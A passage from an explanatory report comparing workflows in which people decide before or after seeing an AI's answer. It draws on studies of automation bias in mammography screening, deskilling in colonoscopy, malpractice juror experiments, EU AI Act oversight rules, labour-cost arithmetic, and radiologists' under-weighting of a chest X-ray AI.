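In PRAIM, radiologists also saw some AI results before opening the images. The software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal", and the tag appeared in the radiologists' worklist. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Clearly normal images take less time anyway, so the tag may explain only part of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such labels "may exploit automation bias" by discouraging needless recalls.

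The tag could also encourage omission errors. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI considered normal, while those in the control group, who used ordinary viewers, found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so by this rough estimate its radiologists may have missed around 16.

This evidence is weak because the numbers are small enough that the difference may well be due to chance, and the radiologists chose which viewer to use. They also recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group, 12 per 1,000 compared with 11, so they weren't obviously passing these examinations without scrutiny. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found 204. A programme could have kept the safety net and dropped the tag, but it would have lost any time the tag saved.

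The choice of viewer is a problem for the whole study. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more cancers in the control group, so the raw detection rates were not comparable. The researchers had to replace their original analysis plan with one that adjusted for which radiologists read each examination and whether the AI had called it normal. Many other checks gave similar results. Some co-authors also worked at Vara, which makes the software. The overall gain is plausible, particularly as MASAI, a properly randomised trial, found a larger one, but its size is less certain than the narrow-looking percentages suggest.

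### An AI that reads without being seen

Another option is to keep the judgements independent until one of the readers flags an examination. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) did this with 55,581 women in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI read each examination without seeing each other's answers. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's output in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

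Because every flagged case went forward, the researchers could work out what would have happened with different combinations of readers.

| Initial readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

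Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found 4% more cancers and led to 4% fewer recalls. For every 100,000 women screened, radiologists would do 100,000 fewer readings and hold 1,562 more discussions. This design resembles the hybrid confirmation tree because disagreements between the radiologist and the AI go to other people. But those people can see the AI's answer, and they also review cases that both the radiologist and the AI flagged.

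Radiologists could not anchor on the AI during the initial reading, so automation bias could arise only in the discussion. There, they seem to have relied on the AI too little. The AI alone flagged 1,898 examinations (6,002 minus 4,104). The discussions led to recalls for only 87 of these women (5%), and 19 of the 87 had cancer. When at least one radiologist had flagged the examination, 40% led to a recall.

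Much of that difference is justified, because only about 1% of the examinations that the AI alone flagged led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 6% of those that a radiologist had flagged. But 22% of the women recalled when only the AI had flagged their examination had cancer, compared with 15% of the other women recalled, so the radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence in those cases. Dembrower and colleagues think the discussion leaned towards "normal" because the participants knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If so, the trial understates what the AI could have found.

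In the last row of the table, the AI alone found almost as many cancers with about half the recalls. That result is limited evidence for dispensing with the first human reader because it still relied on the discussions, in which radiologists could dismiss the AI's false alarms and knew what the human readers had thought. The design also can't reveal cancers that all three readers missed, and the number of women with interval cancers under each combination remains unknown.

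### When the AI reads before the radiologist

All these programmes measured how a whole reading arrangement performed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how the second reader responds to the first. It used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read every case with the boxes visible, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The study randomised whether the AI or a radiologist read first, and whether the second reader knew which.

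| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |

The odds that a second reader overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. This looks like the reverse of automation bias, and it helped close most of the gap between the AI and human first readers. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, because it had raised many more false alarms.

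Another possible explanation for the finding is that the AI made mistakes that were easier to spot. Second readers dismissed 63% of its boxes around large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those around harmless masses. A radiologist who had wrongly flagged something would probably have chosen a more convincing abnormality. The researchers also randomly assigned whether second readers knew if a person or the AI had gone first, which provides a cleaner test. Second readers corrected an error in 19% of readings when they knew and in 14% when they didn't. This suggests that radiologists do adjust their scrutiny to the source, although the figures combine readings that followed a person with those that followed the AI.

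Scepticism about the AI led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that it had correctly marked. They never dismissed a cancer that a colleague had correctly marked. Those 13 cases account for the whole difference in final sensitivity between the two arrangements.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary screening. Cancer was far more common than in a real programme, the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the researchers chose the AI's threshold. With the results reweighted to a realistic cancer rate, radiologists would have recalled about 21% of women with the AI first and 17% with a person first. Both rates are many times the 2% in MASAI. The second readers had also read a summary of the AI's typical failures. None of them read a case without a first opinion, so the experiment can't show how many errors the boxes caused.

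### Marks that are wrong and marks that are missing

Across both arrangements in the Strasbourg experiment, readers corrected 193 of the first reader's 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (38%). Similarly, in the eye-tracking experiment by Yan Chen's team, using the AI made readers much worse at finding the cancers it had missed. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes the participants as readers from the English screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the results.

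AuntMinnie also reports that when the AI marked something harmless, the same readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of cases compared with 21% when reading alone. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because everyone read without AI first and with it six weeks later, but it can't explain why they got worse at finding the cancers the AI had missed. This study is a stronger test of automation bias than MASAI or PRAIM, because the same people read the same cases with and without the AI. It is also much smaller and more artificial, with 60 cases, 14 of them cancers that the AI had missed.

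An earlier eye-tracking study, reported by RSNA (2025), found that AI support helped radiologists devote more attention to suspicious areas. That is useful when the software has marked the cancer and harmful when the cancer is in an unmarked area, where nothing prompts the radiologist to check. It also helps to explain why the order of human and AI reading matters more for some errors than others. In PRAIM, radiologists had to search the whole image before the safety net could alert them, so they could not take the absence of an alert as an early sign that there was nothing to find.

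The Strasbourg results are less alarming than those of Dratsch's mammography experiment. This may be partly because Dratsch's radiologists were first shown a run of correct suggestions, while Sossavi and colleagues warned the readers in their study about the AI's failures.

A much larger American trial may soon provide evidence. BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* lists a trial that aims to include 400,000 participants and finish collecting its main results in March 2028. For examinations in the AI group, the radiologist first sees a one-page AI report with the overall risk of cancer, whereas CAD was intended to be used after the radiologist had read the images. In the United States, usually no second radiologist reads them. The comparison group has no AI, so the trial should show whether the report helps, but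 not whether radiologists would do better if they read the mammogram first.

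## Do skill, law and liability give reasons to have the human decide first?

A hospital might want its radiologists to read first even if this didn't affect the accuracy of today's reports. Reading without help could keep their skills in use. It might also protect them if a patient sues, or help the hospital meet a legal duty to supervise its software.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The most direct evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software draws boxes around possible adenomas on the live video. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

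Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The fall remained statistically significant after adjustment for age and sex.

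The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, especially as they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of the software made them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. If so, "deskilling" is a slightly misleading name for what happened, and extra practice may not fix it.

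Changes in workload or patients may also have affected the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

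Even with the AI on, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived. A change in the patients or the pace of work could explain this. The researchers' explanation also fits if the doctors had become less careful and the software made up for only part of the loss. Comparing these centres with others that had no AI in the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

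The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination on average (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. But because advanced adenomas are rare, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest decline.

### A Norwegian trial with a different answer

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm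 that the polyp is an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenoma found) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more found) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more found) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The situations in the last column differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to reassure a hospital that plans to keep its AI and wants its doctors to manage if the AI fails, because its situation is closer to the Polish one.

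The Norwegian trial is also less reassuring than it first looks:

- For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.
- These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case they had little to lose.
- The less experienced doctors' final phase came, on average, 17 months after their first. Ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.
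- Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.
- Counting only polyps of at least 5 mm could miss a decline in finding smaller ones.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year observational study in which detection rates without AI held steady after the software arrived. They point out that it has the same weakness, since doctors can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons. Sánchez, whose review did not include the Norwegian trial, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirming, which still seems right. The two studies do not settle whether AI weakens unaided performance or, if it does, whether the effect lasts.

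### Would deciding first protect skill?

Neither study tested a human-first workflow. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing as a possible remedy, which is plausible because a doctor who makes the whole judgement on every case keeps practising it. A human-first workflow would be awkward in colonoscopy, where the boxes appear on live video. The endoscopist would have to inspect each stretch of bowel with the software off and then again with it on.

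Requiring the human to decide first may also work less well than it sounds. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on reading mammograms in which people detected significantly less when they expected AI support, and a radiologist in a human-first workflow always expects it. If the Polish endoscopists' problem was loss of effort rather than loss of practice, a compulsory first decision would help only if they put effort into it, and knowing that the software will check their work gives them a reason not to.

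Trainees differ because they have not yet learned the skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, and the researchers expected them to keep some of that gain. They kept almost none of it in an analysis that adjusted for which doctor did each examination but not for differences between patients. The software may have found some polyps for them without teaching them where to look. It usually marked a polyp before the doctor had made a judgment, so the doctor didn't necessarily learn which polyps they would have missed.

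A trainee who tries first and then sees the answer does find this out, which may be why people who decided first in Green and Chen's experiments soon made better first estimates. This is the best reason to think that trying first helps people learn, but the experiments weren't designed to measure learning. Each participant did one session with the algorithm available throughout, so the results can't show whether the improvement would last without it, or whether people would have learned just as much by seeing its estimate straight away.

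People can also learn to repeat the AI's mistakes. If the AI diagnoses dengue fever too often, a trainee who compares each attempt with its answer may start to do the same. Where there is a confirmed diagnosis, a teaching hospital would do better to show trainees that after each attempt instead of the AI's opinion.

A direct test of whether deciding first builds skill would randomly assign trainees to see the AI's marks immediately, to see them only after recording their own reading, or to train without them. Several months later, all three groups would read new cases without AI. If the second group did better than the first, skill would be a good reason to have trainees decide first, even where the AI is more accurate than they are. The reason would be much weaker for experts, who have little left to learn from ordinary cases.

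### Jurors and the second look

A doctor's legal risk from using AI depends partly on how jurors judge the doctor's behaviour (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). In an experiment with 282 adults, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the workflow affects that judgement (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, *Nature Health*, March 2026).

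The participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding in the brain worse, so they ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

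Half of the participants read that the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the second figure is close to the result in scenarios where the radiologist did not use AI. Reading the scan first without the AI seems to have removed the extra blame for contradicting an AI that turned out to be right.

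The two groups' scenarios differed in both how many times the radiologist read the scan and whether the first reading came before the AI's flag, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Jurors might be just as lenient towards a radiologist who saw the flag, read the scan, and then read it again. Participants also judged a short written story, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. The experiment didn't cover cases in which both the radiologist and the AI miss the bleed.

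According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see the single reading as passive deference to the machine. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologist in this story overruled the machine. More likely, two readings looked to jurors like more care than one.

### Better care or a better record?

Bernstein and colleagues presume that reading twice would also reduce automation bias and make diagnoses more accurate, AuntMinnie reports, but they describe this as theoretical. In their own scenario, the second reading doesn't help. The radiologist forms a wrong view, sees a correct warning and keeps the wrong view, and the patient is hurt just as badly as after a single reading. People who decide first are prone to this kind of underreliance, as the veterinary radiologists showed.

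The incentive could even reward worse care. Suppose that the AI correctly flags bleeds in 100 patients. Radiologists who read once, after seeing the flag, reject 10 of the flags, and radiologists who read first reject 14 because they are more attached to their own answers. If every injured patient sued and verdicts followed the rates in the experiment, each group would lose about seven cases (74.7% of 10 and 52.9% of 14), but reading first would have left four more patients with a worsened bleed. The numbers of rejected flags are invented, but for any numbers, radiologists who read first could reject about 40% more correct warnings before their legal risk matched that of radiologists who read once.

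However, legal fear can also make doctors defer too much to the AI, as two readers in Kim's aneurysm experiment admitted. If a recorded first reading made it safer to disagree with the AI, doctors like these might order fewer needless MRI scans. They would probably also dismiss a few real aneurysms, since disagreeing would be safer whether the AI's mark was right or wrong. Whether patients gain depends on how often the marks are right and how bad each kind of mistake is, which jurors in a single case cannot know.

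A record of first decisions also lets a hospital work out how often its radiologists switch to the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong, and whether their unaided reading is getting worse. This works only if each first decision comes from a proper reading of the scan. A quick "normal" entered without one would look careful in court but make the data unreliable. Timing each first reading would help to expose this, although a patient's lawyer could also use the times as evidence.

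### Blaming the hospital

Patients can blame the hospital as well as the doctor. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. They also said they would be more likely to complain and take legal action.

A companion study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the three arrangements:

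- In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role.
- In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an output, and the doctor reviews it or builds on it.
- In interactive collaboration, the doctor actively works the AI's input into an independent assessment.

People blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less inclined to complain, when the collaboration was interactive. In the sequential arrangement, the AI goes first. The interactive arrangement is the closest to having the doctor decide first, but as described, it doesn't require the doctor to record anything before seeing the AI's output. It also differs from the others in how involved the doctor is. The result is therefore better evidence that the public wants an active doctor than that it cares whether the doctor decides first. The participants also reported what they thought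 they would do, which may not match what injured patients do.

Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process and not as a standalone decision-maker. As with the mock-jury result, the benefit comes from the appearance of human judgement. A hospital could follow the advice by rewriting a leaflet, but patients benefit only if it also changes how its doctors work.

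### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education and border control, and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that allows people to oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

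Article 14 therefore calls for awareness of automation bias, which has a poor record of preventing errors. In Skitka's experiment, even training that explained automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. An organisation could train its staff well, satisfy this part of the Article and still find that they approve most of the AI's mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with requirements like this one. It also lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though in less specific terms than Article 14.

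Article 14 does not specify whether the person or the AI should decide first. It requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, which the provider can build into the system or leave for the user organisation to carry out. As part of complying, a provider could therefore hide the AI's answer until the person has recorded a decision, but it could also choose other measures.

The Article sets out only one detailed procedure, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most obvious uses.

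This procedure resembles double reading, but it is AI-first, because both people start from the system's match. Its value depends on how independent their checks are. If each person would wrongly confirm 20 out of 100 false matches, four would get past both if their errors were independent, but all 20 would if the second person went along with the first. The word "separately" suggests that each person should do their own check, but the Article gives no method for ensuring this. The rule also does nothing about people the system fails to recognise, because the checkers have no match to review.

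### When the duties start, and who escapes them

None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act was due to bring in most of its high-risk obligations on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
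|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A hospital using AI to read scans therefore does not have to comply until August 2028 at the earliest. The Commission can also limit how the Act applies in sectors whose own laws contain equivalent requirements for AI, so medical software may come under a different version of the rule. The same amendment softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, whereas they previously had to ensure it.

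The order of decisions may affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the list of stand-alone uses from the high-risk category, including those that only improve the result of a "previously completed human activity". Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the nature and degree of human involvement may help a provider argue for this exemption. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) stresses, however, that having a human in the loop doesn't by itself exempt a system.

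An AI that checks a decision someone has already made seems to be a candidate for exemption from high-risk classification, although a second opinion that often changes the decision arguably does more than improve it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude profiling from the exemption, so a tool that scores job applicants would probably remain high-risk even if a recruiter had scored them first. The provider makes the initial assessment of whether its system is exempt and has to register the system.

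If providers succeed with this argument, a company that puts its AI second, partly to prevent automation bias, could, oddly, be exempt from the Article that requires it to guard against automation bias. Much would then depend on whether its customers really completed their own decision before looking at the AI's answer. American experience with computer-aided detection suggests that telling users to read the images first is not enough to ensure that they do.

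## How much of the saving is left when a person decides first?

When people decide every case before seeing the AI's answer, they do the whole task themselves, so nearly all the labour that an AI-first workflow saves is lost. This is slightly slower than having one person decide each case without AI, but it still saves a great deal of labour for an organisation that used to have two people decide each case.

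### Five workflows for 10,000 cases

The figures in this example are illustrative. An office has 10,000 yes-or-no cases. A person needs 4 minutes to decide a case unaided, 1.5 minutes to review an answer from the AI, and half a minute to consider a second opinion after deciding. The person and the AI disagree on 35% of cases, as they would if the person were right 75% of the time, the AI were right 80% of the time, and their errors were independent. The example leaves out the AI's running costs.

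| Workflow | Minutes per case | Total hours | Compared with one person | Compared with two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 4 | 667 | – | −667 |
| AI-first: a person reviews every AI answer | 1.5 | 250 | −417 | −1,083 |
| Human-first: the AI's answer appears only on disagreement | 4 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 4.175 | 696 | +29 | −637 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 4 + 0.35 × 4 = 5.4 | 900 | +233 | −433 |
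| Two people | 8 | 1,333 | +667 | – |

In the human-first row, an office that had one person on each case and hoped to save 417 hours with an AI would instead spend 29 hours more than before. An office that had two people on each case would save 637 hours, almost half its labour. European breast screening programmes could add an AI and still cut the number of readings because they start with two readers.

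The figure for two people doesn't include the time needed to settle their disagreements. Two people who are each right 75% of the time disagree on 37.5% of cases, so getting a third opinion on those would add 250 hours, for a total of 1,583. The tree takes 43% less time than that.

### What an avoided error costs

Measuring only the hours saved favours whichever workflow checks least. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst saved 28 more minutes but left in two wrong figures that somebody will have to deal with later.

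To compare such cases, Lijo defines a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but three more tasks per hundred contain an error, the break-even cost is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool is worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours to fix. Health economists use the same calculation to decide whether a treatment is worth its price.

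In the office, the human-first workflow takes 26,750 more minutes than AI-first review. The extra time would come to about four and a half hours per additional error avoided if the workflow avoided 100 more errors, or 54 minutes if it avoided 500 more.

The number it would actually avoid could be zero or negative. Suppose, as in the earlier example on anchoring, that deciding first lowers the hit rate from 0.44 to 0.34 and the false alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.20.

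| AI's accuracy | Person alone | AI-first | Human-first | Cost of each error that human-first avoids, compared with AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 9 hours |
| 80% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 78.8% | None avoided: 50 more errors |

With the better AI, the human-first workflow is slower and less accurate than AI-first review, so it can't be justified however serious the errors are. With the weaker AI, it avoids 50 errors in 10,000 cases, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than nine hours of work. If deciding first lowered the false alarm rate but left the hit rate unchanged, it would avoid 150 errors with the 80% AI, at about three hours of work per error avoided.

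Compared with one person working alone, adding the second opinion takes 29 more hours and corrects 380 more errors than it causes, or under five minutes for each. An organisation that already has people making these decisions, and does not plan to cut their hours, therefore has a good reason to add an AI as a second opinion. The tree takes more time but avoids 745 errors that the human-first workflow would make, at about 16 minutes each, or about 40 minutes each if the person, the AI and the tie-breaker share errors to the extent assumed earlier.

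### When checking takes as long as doing

All of this assumes that a person can review an AI's answer in 1.5 minutes. If a proper review meant doing the task again, AI-first review would take 667 hours too, so there would be no saving to lose by deciding first.

How long a check takes depends on the kind of work. Someone can confirm in seconds that a computer program passes its tests, but must look at an entire scan to confirm that it contains no aneurysm. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), when software cannot check the output, human review effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, even for routine work such as standard reports. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result as separate quantities, so a fall in one need not lower the other.

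A review also takes longer when it finds something. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who hands a task to an AI, checks the result, and redoes the task after spotting an error:

expected time = checking time + (chance the AI is wrong × chance the worker notices × time to redo the task)

If the worker notices half of the errors, the office's figures give 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.9 minutes a case, or 317 hours in total. The total is 250 hours only if the worker never redoes anything.

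Huang and colleagues also show that a worker with no automation bias might still skip the check, because checking is worthwhile only if the likely benefit of a corrected answer exceeds the time spent. For the worker in the office who notices half of the errors, a right answer must be worth at least 25 minutes more than a wrong one if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 85 minutes more if it is right 95% of the time. If the difference is worth an hour, the worker will check the weaker AI and accept the stronger one's answers unchecked. The employer may lose far more than an hour from each error, and would prefer that the worker check both. Small differences in skill at spotting errors can also abruptly switch a worker from checking to not checking.

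Some of the time that AI appears to save may therefore come from automation bias. In Lijo's model, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error and believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does. If the AI errs often enough that even this worker checks a little, the worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes, counting the later consequences of missed errors. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI model that reviewed draft briefs containing nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but a person with the same belief has the same reason to stop checking.

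### Measured times

For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations that took experts an average of seven hours. They estimated the time needed if an expert asks a model for the work, reviews it, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if the model still falls short. OpenAI's announcement had said that models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the speedup with GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times once the expert's review and repairs are counted. Review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every draft were perfect. Newer models produce usable drafts more often, which brings the speedup closer to that limit, but only faster review can raise the limit.

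People who hand over whole tasks to AI may lose time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that workers who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster than those working without it, while workers who had it do the entire task were 17.7% slower. The second group spent their time reviewing and debugging. They also tended to be less expert, so AI use may not explain all of the difference.

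Two studies of radiologists reading aneurysm scans found opposite effects on reading time. Kim and colleagues' radiologists were faster with software. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists read 100 scans of the same type with and without AI, about 40 days apart, and both were slower with it.

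| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm scans, nine radiologists (Kim and colleagues, mean) | 179 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Aneurysm scans, junior radiologist (Di Noto and colleagues, median) | 107 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Aneurysm scans, senior radiologist (Di Noto and colleagues, median) | 89 seconds | 103 seconds |

Neither reader became significantly more accurate. The junior reader's sensitivity rose from 78% to 83%, and the senior's stayed at 87%. The AI found only 74% of the aneurysms and marked an average of 1.6 harmless spots per scan. Di Noto and colleagues blame the extra time on those false marks and on the second image that readers had to open to see them. The study had only two readers, both from one hospital, so it can show that AI assistance sometimes slows readers down, but not how often.

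With Kim's ratio, AI-first review in the office would take about 507 hours, so deciding first would add 189 hours instead of 446. With the junior radiologist's ratio, AI-first review would take 760 hours, longer than deciding first. The second comparison understates the time needed to decide first, because an AI that marks harmless spots on most scans would also disagree with the reviewer in far more than 35% of cases, and considering each disagreement would take time.

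The studies that compared the two orders directly are consistent with this. Neither the veterinary radiologists nor the physicians who consulted a chatbot took much longer when they decided first, probably because the AI-first groups also did most of the work themselves.

### Radiologists with a better AI and no better results

The largest study of these costs is the experiment with 227 radiologists that Pranav Rajpurkar described at the transplant symposium. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports it in full. The radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, examined chest X-rays of past patients. An academic AI system called CheXpert gave a probability for each of several findings. It saw only the image, while radiologists normally also know the patient's symptoms, vital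 signs and laboratory results.

The researchers varied both kinds of information, so each X-ray came with the AI's probabilities, the clinical history, both or neither. They used three designs, because each has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each condition. Nobody could remember an earlier answer, but the researchers could not compare one person's readings of the same patient.
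- 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Memory of the AI's answer could not affect the unaided readings, but a second look might have helped by itself.

The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so the results measure agreement with expert opinion, which may occasionally be wrong.

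The AI alone outperformed 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with their own would have outperformed 86%. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, as Rajpurkar reported, did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history cut their average distance from the correct answer by 4%. Radiologists took 2.79 minutes per patient on average, and the AI made them about 4% slower. At that rate, AI-first review in the office would take 693 hours, and deciding first would take 696.

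To find out why the AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. The calculation uses odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from own reading)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more common its score is among patients with the finding than among those without. Someone who combined this evidence perfectly with their own estimate would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for themselves. If a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 30% and then sees an AI score that is four times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't, the ideal estimate is 63%, but the radiologists' weights give about 40%.

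Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. It cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, since a person who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The harm came from a different mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding and the AI gives a patient a 30% probability of having it. On its own, that score is evidence for the finding. But if the radiologist has already seen a shadow on the image and put the chance at 50%, a score of 30% based on the same shadow may be a reason to lower that estimate, whereas radiologists tended to raise it.

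In a quarter of readings, the AI's help moved the radiologist's probability nearly ten points closer to the correct answer. In the rest, it moved the probability three or four points further away, and the effects cancelled out.

The human-first workflow is meant to keep people from giving the AI too much weight, but these radiologists gave it too little. Deciding first also doesn't stop people from counting the same shadow twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's. The researchers found no sign that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality.

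### Either the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should read each X-ray. They chose based on the AI's probability for one finding, airspace opacity. They set the cost of a human reading at $10 and the AI's at zero, and counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, in line with the radiologists' own choices.

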